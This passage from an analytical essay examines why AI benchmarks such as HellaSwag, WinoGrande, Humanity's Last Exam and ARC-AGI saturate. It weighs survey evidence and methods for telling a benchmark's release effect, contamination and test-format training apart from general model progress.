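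Systems built for the ARC Prize competition have also improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year, and that the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. By then, however, frontier models had already scored higher on both benchmarks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement advertised the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, so the company plainly cared about the benchmark. But nobody has documented a frontier developer training on games made to resemble those in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to make such training less useful by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them unlike the public ones.

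Recent scores suggest that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on something besides the ability that ARC-AGI-2 measures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 could come from practice on similar games, a different test setup, or the training in long sequences of actions that developers already give their models to make them useful as coding agents.

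## What the cases have in common and what larger surveys add

The table compares the seven benchmark families, with a separate row for each version of ARC-AGI. The launch score is the best model result at or soon after release, and the last column gives the most informative evidence on whether releasing the benchmark sped up progress.

| Benchmark | What the builders selected | Filtering model | Launch score | Later high score | Best evidence on a release effect |
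|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (2018) | Wrong answers | Four small style models | 59.2% | 86.3% after two months | Against: GPT, which OpenAI announced without a SWAG score, accounts for 19 of the 27 points |
| HellaSwag (2019) | Wrong answers | BERT-Large | 47.3% | 85.2% after ten weeks, 95.3% after almost four years | Against, for the early jump: RoBERTa's developers were testing on other benchmarks |
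| WinoGrande (2019) | Whole questions | Linear classifiers using RoBERTa's embeddings | 79.1% | 91.2% by early 2022 | For: training on it raised RoBERTa's score on COPA by 4 points |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 (2019) | Newly written items | Several copies of RoBERTa-Large | 48.3% | 74.8% in 2023 | For: training on its data raised RoBERTa's score on a numerical test from 62% to 81% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (2022) | Whole tasks | The best earlier models, compared with people | 73.9% | Over 90% after about 15 months | Against: a new prompt had added 17 points before release |
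| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Questions | Four to six frontier models | 8.0% | 54.8% after about 20 months | Unclear: general progress could explain the rise, but developers cared about the score |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Puzzles | None | 20% | 75.7% at the end of 2024 | For: prize teams were 37 points ahead of the best general-purpose model |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Puzzles that people solved | None for individual puzzles | 3.0% | 95.8% after 18 months | Weakly for: one model knew ARC's colour code without being told |
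| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games that people finished | Random key presses | 0.5% | 62.7% after five months | Unclear: OpenAI advertised its score, but nobody has documented training on similar games |

We can't tell much about how fast a benchmark's scores rose from whether its builders filtered it against a model. Logits allow a fairer comparison of speed than percentage points because the launch scores differ so much. Over the periods in the table, ARC-AGI-3 rose by about 13 logits a year, HellaSwag by about 10 (measured over its first ten weeks) and SWAG by about 9. ARC-AGI-2 rose by about 4, Humanity's Last Exam by about 1.6 and BIG-Bench Hard by about 1. WinoGrande, Adversarial NLI and ARC-AGI-1 each rose by between 0.3 and 0.6. So both the fastest and the slowest include benchmarks with a serious model filter and benchmarks without one.

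Filtering had a more consistent effect on how much the top score rose. Without the filters, it would have risen by about 3 points instead of 12 on WinoGrande, and by perhaps as little as 9 instead of 47 on Humanity's Last Exam.

The clearest evidence for a release effect comes from the three benchmarks whose scores rose most slowly, perhaps partly because researchers had years to respond to them. A fast rise is therefore a poor indicator of where release effects occurred.

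### What made some rises fast

The timing of new kinds of model explains much of the difference in how fast benchmarks saturate, as SWAG, HellaSwag and the ARC-AGI benchmarks show. Ott and colleagues found that unusually large gains across many language tasks clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019, as we would expect if better models were raising scores everywhere.

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, describes three such jumps in recent years. First, models from around GPT-4 onwards could do many of the easier question-answering tasks. Reasoning models then saturated some mathematics benchmarks, and he says some supposedly hard ones were completely saturated when o1 came out. More recently, coding agents started to work. Scores on GPQA also rose sharply around o1, but that benchmark lasted about two years in all.

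The similarity of the items also matters, and it is the main difference between HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI. The gap between the filtering model and the frontier matters too, because a weak filter leaves in items that better models can answer immediately.

Models can even saturate a benchmark's tasks before it is released. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but whose code it cannot read. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, expected it to be very hard, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Publication cannot have caused that, although the general demand for coding tools surely contributed.

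### A survey of 60 benchmarks

Seven families are too few to show how benchmarks usually behave, and they are all famous. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues, covers 60 text benchmarks, including six of the seven families here. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed.

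To measure this, the researchers take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and compare the gap with a margin of error based on the number of items, n:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. This gap was 1 point and the standard error was 3.4 points, so the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

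Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. These counts depend heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual margin of error divides by the number of problems, n, but the researchers divide by √n so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. This treats MATH-500 as if it had 22 problems. With the usual formula, its index would be 0.14, which is low on the paper's scale. When the researchers tried the usual formula on all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, but the ranking hardly changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

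The index also doesn't show whether a benchmark has been solved. It uses the top score as its estimate of the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. If the top five models all scored between 2% and 3% on a benchmark of 120 tasks, the index would be 0.98. Akhtar and colleagues recognise the problem and call this situation stagnation. Their example is LiveBench, which has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

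### Age, test size and hidden answers

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The share with an index of at least 0.7 was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. In a regression that included many properties, age and test size were most consistently associated with saturation.

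Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula depends on the number of items. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the index is 0.93 for a test with 100 items and 0.47 for one with 10,000. A larger test does separate close competitors better, but the finding does not show that models take longer to master it.

The survey found no sign that keeping test answers private prevents saturation, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. Even if privacy halved the rate of saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one in four chance that two or more of those four would be saturated. So the survey leaves open whether keeping answers private helps, and the paper's general statement that private test sets have limited impact is too strong.

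Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The researchers suggest that expert and adversarial design may slow saturation, and name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as benchmarks that had lasted. The top models have since saturated BIG-Bench Hard and the first two versions of ARC-AGI. The survey depended on public leaderboards, which the researchers acknowledge often leave out new models.

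### Exposure or a passing frontier

Akhtar and colleagues think older benchmarks are more saturated because of accumulated exposure. Developers repeatedly test their models on the same items and choose training methods that raise the scores, and some of the answers may end up in the training data. Over time the top models converge. The researchers add that their analysis does not identify the cause directly.

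Difficulty selection could also explain why older benchmarks are more saturated, since the best models have had more time to surpass the difficulty chosen, whether or not anyone trained for those benchmarks. If so, adversarial design should delay saturation, because models start further from the maximum score.

The survey's figures on popularity fit the selection reading slightly better. If exposure were the main cause, benchmarks that developers used heavily should be more saturated than neglected ones of the same age. But after adjusting for age, the survey found a correlation of only 0.05 between saturation and how often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports. The correlation with citations was 0.22, which could easily be chance. This is a weak test, because benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, so the sample contains few neglected ones,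 and a small effect would be hard to detect among 60 benchmarks.

The regression would need to include each benchmark's distance from the frontier at launch to separate the two explanations. The predictors listed in the paper are age, test size, measures of adoption, public access, answer format, use of templates, languages, method of construction and known faults. They do not include launch score or distance from the frontier, although the researchers recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper, such as GPT-4's 38.8% on GPQA Diamond.

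Without a measure of difficulty at launch, the association between a benchmark's age and its saturation mixes the effect of exposure with that of ordinary progress. The apparent advantage of expert-written benchmarks is also hard to interpret, because experts may write items that resist training or may just write harder ones. Adding models' scores at launch would help, though a score near 0% is a poor guide to how far a benchmark is beyond the best models.

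### Earlier and narrower surveys

Ott and colleagues cover a longer history, using language and computer vision results up to 2022 from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. To study the shapes of the curves, they required each benchmark to have at least five record-setting results spread over at least a year. Only 654 of the 3,765 benchmarks, about one in six, qualified.

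These benchmarks had 1,079 curves in total, since some use several kinds of score. An algorithm sorted the curves into three groups. In the largest, with 460 curves, scores grew steadily. Another 378 curves rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed nearly flat before a sudden rise. An early rise followed by a plateau was therefore common, but not the usual pattern.

Ott and colleagues note that a plateau in this data may mean that models reached the ceiling, methods stopped improving, or researchers lost interest. The shape of the curve doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. They also estimate that the website had captured only about a third of record-setting results. If so, gradual progress will look like a few large jumps.

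*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) covers a much smaller and more recent group of 52 benchmarks, using results reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It counts a benchmark as saturated once any model has scored at least 80%. By that rule, 27 were saturated and 25 were not. Fifteen of those 25 came out in 2025, eight in 2024, and only two earlier.

The paper says that models had surpassed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, but its figures contradict this. Models still scored below 80% on ten of those benchmarks. Even if all 27 saturated benchmarks were also released before 2025, models had surpassed only 27 of 37, or 73%.

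Most of the unsolved benchmarks were new, which is also unsurprising given how builders choose tasks and that developers want to report results that leave room for improvement. Deveci and Ataman notice that scores tend to fall when developers move to a harder benchmark, and suspect that earlier gains were often specific to the old one. That may be true in some cases, but scores would also fall if models had improved at the whole subject and the new benchmark contained harder questions, a possibility the paper mentions.

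### Items crowd around current models

The way benchmark builders choose difficulty can affect the whole field even if each builder chooses reasonably. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that we can't learn much from the shape of a benchmark curve, because percentage points are not natural units of progress. Combining many benchmarks could help if the distortions caused by uneven difficulty cancel out.

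Lizka doubts that they will. When existing benchmarks can't separate the leading models, people want new ones that can, and builders supply tasks near the ability of those models. The distortions then point in the same direction. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar assumption in an economic model, where an item is most useful for comparing frontier models when its difficulty equals their capability, and less useful when it is easier or harder. The model is theoretical, but it shows why there is so much demand for items close to the frontier.

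Some benchmark builders have recommended this. Zellers and colleagues wrote that once models solved HellaSwag, researchers should build another dataset in the same format and see where the new models failed. El Filali and Bedar advise designing benchmarks on which frontier models initially score below 10%, which also ties each new benchmark to the models available at the time.

The choice of difficulty can have a large effect on how fast scores rise. Suppose builders release ten benchmarks in one year, each with a slope of 4 and a difficulty half a unit above the frontier. The best model scores 12% on each. If the frontier gains 0.689 units over the next year, the best score on each rises to 68%, a gain of 56 points. If the builders had spread their items evenly over a range of four units around the frontier, the same progress would have added about 17 points.

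All ten rises reflect a single advance of the frontier. Lizka similarly suggests, using invented numbers, that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may be worth only about three independent data points. Lizka says that the post is not carefully vetted and that its author has no real background in benchmarking, and nobody has measured how strongly items cluster across the field. But such clustering is plausible, and the launch scores that builders aim for are evidence that it happens.

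*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) studied 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and found that scores on the benchmarks passed 90% at different times. As each benchmark saturated, it stopped showing differences between models, so researchers who compare models from distant years have to rely on a changing set of tests.

### The benchmarks that surveys miss

Every survey here uses published results, so it leaves out benchmarks that nobody adopted. Builders also drop some tasks before release. Burnham recommends publishing a small sample of hard tasks early and moving to another project if models solve it. This is a sensible way to save money, but it means many tasks that models could already do never become benchmarks with a launch score.

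Developers then choose which published benchmarks to report. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) notes that developers now compare models mainly in company blog posts and press releases rather than in peer-reviewed papers, and that they highlight selected benchmarks there. If developers ignore benchmarks on which every model scores zero, surveys will miss some of the benchmarks whose scores rise most slowly and make saturation look faster than it is.

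Other omissions have the opposite effect. Deveci and Ataman found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their scores are high. A survey of benchmarks in current use will therefore miss some that saturated quickly, and the old ones it includes will be unusually durable. This may be one reason why Akhtar and colleagues found such a weak age trend. Ott and colleagues' rule for curve shapes could also exclude a benchmark that models solved in two or three large steps.

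Benchmarks can also go unused for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. The popular ones more often had their own leaderboard (35% against none) and a first or last author from a leading company or university (50% against 20%). The seven properties compared did not include launch score, so we don't know whether it also affected adoption.

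Ignored benchmarks matter most for estimating the effect of releasing a benchmark, because they were released and developers did not respond. Suppose builders publish 100 benchmarks and 50 of them attract regular results. If models saturate 40 of those 50 within two years, a survey of those 50 will report a saturation rate of 80%. If today's models could also solve 40 of the 50 ignored benchmarks, attention made little difference to how many were solved. If they could solve only 10, attention may have mattered a great deal, unless the ignored benchmarks were harder to begin with. None of these surveys tested current models on the ignored benchmarks.

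## How to check whether selection explains a rise

Surveys cover many benchmarks, so they can't show how much of one benchmark's rise in scores came from its release. Four checks on that benchmark can help narrow this down. Two of them, rerunning the filtering models and testing models on the discarded items, show how much of the rise comes from the filter. The other two, testing models trained before the release and predicting scores from other benchmarks, help show whether models improved more than they would have without the release.

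### Rerun the filtering models

The simplest check is to run the filtering models several more times on the finished benchmark and start the curve from their average score. In the earlier example of selection on noise, this would raise the starting score from 0% to 21%. Humanity's Last Exam did a rerun like this before publishing its launch scores.

A rerun needs the same version of the model and the same test format. Companies retire old models, so somebody has to rerun a closed model soon after launch. The format matters because models can answer HellaSwag's questions by choosing a lettered option or by rating how probable each ending is, and *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that they did notably worse when choosing a lettered option.

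Running the old model with the newest prompt and tools, as Suzgun and colleagues did on BIG-Bench Hard, can also separate gains due to better elicitation from gains due to better models.

A rerun doesn't correct for weaknesses that only the filtering model has. To estimate those, a tester can also test models from the same date that the builders did not use for filtering. If one of them beats the filtering model by much more than it does on ordinary tests, as RoBERTa did on the first round of Adversarial NLI, its score is the better starting point. These checks correct only the first point on the curve, so they don't explain what happened after launch.

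### Score the discarded items

A tester can also compare the rise on the published benchmark with the gain on its unfiltered version. A filter that removes 60% of the items can turn a 12-point gain on the full set into a 30-point gain on the published one, by the earlier formula for discarded items.

This check requires the discarded items and reliable answers to them, but benchmark builders rarely publish these. Humanity's Last Exam rejected about 57,000 attempts before any human reviewer saw them, so scores on those would be hard to interpret. Models may also have scored near the ceiling on the full set, including the discarded items, at launch, as BERT-Large may have on HellaSwag's WikiHow questions. That would leave little room to measure later gains.

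The larger weakness is that a release effect would raise both scores, so the comparison shows how much the filter enlarged the rise but not why the models improved. It can't reveal memorisation either, because the full set contains the published items. To detect memorisation, a tester needs a private set of similar items, like the one for Humanity's Last Exam.

Altering published items is an easier substitute. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder for anyone, so familiarity with the originals may explain only part of the drop.

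### Test models trained before the release

Publishing a benchmark can't influence a model whose training has already ended. If such a model scores well above the launch score, the difference is not a release effect. This is probably true of o3-mini's score on Humanity's Last Exam.

The tester needs to know when all training ended, including the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. The date of the newest text in the training data is not enough, because training can continue long after that date. The developer must also have had no early access to the benchmark. The check covers only the first months after the benchmark's release, because every new frontier model after that will have finished training after the benchmark came out.

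*What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came close to a controlled version of this check. The researchers used eight models with the same design and training recipe, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. If copies of a benchmark had spread across the web and helped later models, those trained on pages from the years after its release should have assigned higher probability to the right answers. The researchers found no such change on six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They also searched a sample of the training text for passages from the questions. Only 2% to 3% of questions had a match, and most matches came from the questions' source pages, such as WikiHow articles.

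The eight models were all small, with 4 billion parameters each. They also shared a recipe, so the test leaves out anything developers do deliberately to raise a score.

Other models do seem to have trained on test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models (models without the later assistant training) keep writing after they had answered a question, and counted the other test items they reproduced in full, with answers. None reproduced any HellaSwag items or more than 4% of BIG-Bench Hard, but one, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the HumanEval programming problems. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, that model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last of the four. These counts are minimums, because a model may also have seen items it can't recite.

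### Predict the score from other tests

The last check is to estimate a later model's capability from its scores on other benchmarks and use that estimate to predict its score on this one. A score well above the prediction suggests that something specific to this benchmark raised it.

For example, suppose a benchmark has a launch score of 10% and a slope of 4, and the frontier grows by 0.55 capability units a year. In the logistic model from earlier, the launch score has a logit of −2.20. A year of growth adds 4 × 0.55 = 2.20, which brings the logit to about 0. A logit of 0 is a score of 50%, so the best model should score about that after a year if the release had no effect.

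If the best model actually scores 55%, it is only 0.05 units ahead of the prediction, or about one month of progress, which leaves little for a release effect to explain. If it scores 85%, a logit of 1.73, it is 0.43 units ahead, or 0.8 years of progress.

The gap of 0.43 units is large. Ho and colleagues used three families of Llama models to estimate how capability grows with training computation. By their average estimate, a developer would need about 13 times as much computation to gain that much. The estimates for the individual families range from 9 to 37 times.

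Zeng and Papailiopoulos (*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 2026) measured how far predictions of this kind usually miss. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some, and predicted the hidden scores from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, and 4.8 points for newly released models with five known scores each. If the prediction is 50%, a result of 55% is therefore an ordinary miss, while a result of 85% is off by about seven times the median error.

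But their method isn't designed to find release effects. It learns partly from other models' scores on the same benchmark, so an effect that raised every later model's score would become part of the prediction. It also uses scores from different test setups, and the setup alone can change a score by more than 5 points.

A test for a release effect must leave the benchmark out of the capability estimate, because including it hides part of the effect. Suppose capability is a simple average of five tests, including the benchmark. If a model is 0.43 units ahead on the benchmark alone, its estimated capability rises by about 0.09 units, and the gap between its benchmark result and that estimate shrinks to about 0.34.

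The slope is a bigger problem because nearly all models score close to the bottom at launch, which gives little evidence of how quickly scores will rise. The table shows the predicted score after a year for different assumed slopes, again from a launch score of 10%. The second growth rate is Ho and colleagues' estimate for the period since April 2024.

| Assumed slope | Growth of 0.55 a year | Growth of 0.689 a year |
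|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 50% | 64% |
| 6 | 75% | 87% |
| 8 | 90% | 96% |

A score of 85% is far above the prediction with a slope of 4, but slightly below the prediction with a slope of 6 and the faster growth rate. Fitting the slope after more scores come in doesn't solve the problem, because a release effect would make the fitted slope steeper. Fitting it only to models whose training ended before the release would be safer, if enough of them score above zero.

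Ho and colleagues also think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet. A prediction based on that difficulty would be too low, and ordinary progress would look like a release effect. Basing the prediction on the launch score instead avoids this but adds noise. On a benchmark with 100 items, a launch score of 10% has a standard error of 3 points. A launch score of 7% would lower the prediction to 40%, and one of 13% would raise it to 57%.

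Finally, the other tests may also have release effects. If developers trained for those tests, the model will look more capable than it is, and the prediction will be too high. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that developers had reported with benchmarks they had not, and found a gap of 0.12 units, which could be due to chance. If the later model's capability were overstated by that much, the prediction in the example would be 62% instead of 50%, hiding a release effect of 12 percentage points.

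Capability estimates may also partly reflect other changes over time, such as a growing habit of training for benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the main factor behind models' benchmark scores closely tracks their release dates. Adjusting the scores for release date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%.

### Practice for a type of test

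The best evidence that developers train for benchmarks comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). Training on the test task means using knowledge of how people will test a model to decide how to train it. A developer can do this without using the test questions, for example by adding many other multiple-choice questions to the training data.

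The researchers compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then, including adding question-and-answer data to the main training text and choosing the mix of data by testing it on benchmarks. For the same training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

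They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material before testing it again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them fell to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

In another experiment, the researchers used only older models and gave some of them the practice. Those models gained a lead over the rest of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the lead newer models had shown. This gap disappeared after all the older models received further practice.

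The most useful result here comes from HellaSwag, which usually takes the ending a model rates most probable as its answer. Tested this way, newer models did no better than older ones with the same training computation. The researchers then listed the four endings as options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does. The newer models now led by 11 points, although the questions and endings were the same. After every model had practised on multiple-choice questions, the gap was about 1 point and no longer significant.

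The researchers also made the reverse change on MMLU. When they scored answers by the probability the models assigned to each one, instead of using lettered options, the newer models' lead disappeared.

These results suggest that developers had been preparing models for multiple-choice tests, whether or not they had HellaSwag in mind. The newer models were better at answering in a particular format but no better at recognising which ending made sense, which shows that a score can rise without an increase in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. By the definition used here, an 11-point gain of this kind is not a release effect on everyday inference, even if benchmarks caused it.

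The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because practising on 600,000 mathematics problems may improve a model's mathematics as well as its familiarity with the test. If so, equal scores after practice don't show that the older models had the same ability beforehand, and some of the newer models' lead may have been real. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this kind of training as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

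The causal argument assumes that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as including similar material in its original training, and that every model was fine-tuned until more would not help. The second assumption may not hold for every test. On BIG-Bench Hard, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead from 2.5 points to 1.5, which was no longer significant. But on a set of hard mathematics problems, the lead fell only from 1.6 points to 1.3 and remained significant, perhaps because the fine-tuning problems used less mathematical notation than the test.

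The study also compared models at equal computation, so it leaves out progress from larger training runs. It can't isolate the effect of any single release either, because the models' new skill at multiple-choice questions would have helped on many benchmarks, including some published after training began.

### Giving every model the same practice

The same approach could improve predictions from other tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and Adversarial NLI. Model rankings then became much more similar across benchmarks, with the average rank correlation between two benchmarks rising from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means the same order. A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, so a single capability number describes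 models better after they have all had the same fine-tuning.

However, Zhang and colleagues could use only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and none of their models had more than 14 billion parameters. Many newer benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, have only a test set, and outsiders usually can't fine-tune the leading closed models as they wish.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, describe a method that needs no separate training set. The model trains on the benchmark's own questions but is given the official answer to only one. It answers each of the other questions many times, and the training rewards its most frequent answer. They say the older method depends too much on the choice of training data, which changed one model's accuracy on MATH-500 by over 16%.

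They applied their method to a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, those versions led the original by 27 points on average. After all the models had equal practice on the task, the lead almost vanished. But one version, trained on the output of the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. So some training aimed at mathematics seems to have produced a lasting improvement, while much of the rest mostly made the model familiar with the task.

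Giving all AI models the same tuning before a test might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves that its model of current benchmarks has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing strategy. It also proves that with equal tuning, under mild conditions, there is exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the AI models by underlying quality.

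Published benchmarks can help developers find better training data, and the gains can extend beyond the benchmarks they target. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers selected web documents that resembled the training examples of ten benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Models trained on those documents did as well on the ten benchmarks as models trained with 2.1 times as much computation on a strong standard dataset, but lost some of their broader abilities. When the researchers selected documents to resemble 39 other benchmarks instead, the resulting models still did at least as well on the original ten as models trained on the standard dataset.

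Using 2.1 times as much computation adds about 0.12 capability units by Ho and colleagues' average estimate, which is less than three months of frontier progress. This conversion is rough because the experiment used much smaller models than today's, and developers can also target a benchmark in other ways. But 0.12 units is far below the 0.43 in the worked example, so better selection of web text alone would be unlikely to explain a gap that large.

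### The odds after a fast rise

A check's result can change the odds of a release effect much more than a fast rise can. We update the odds by multiplying them by the probability of the observation if there was a release effect, divided by its probability if there wasn't. Suppose a score 0.43 units ahead of the prediction has a probability of 0.4 with a release effect and 0.1 without one. Observing that score multiplies the odds by 4, so someone who was 20% confident in a release effect becomes 50% confident.

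Fast saturation by itself is much weaker evidence of a release effect. The first section's invented probabilities of fast saturation were 0.9 with a release effect and 0.8 without one. With those numbers, seeing fast saturation multiplies the odds of a release effect by only 1.125, which raises 20% confidence to 22%. Ten benchmarks that saturated quickly would multiply the odds by about 3.2 if each were independent evidence, but a single advance in frontier models may have saturated them all.
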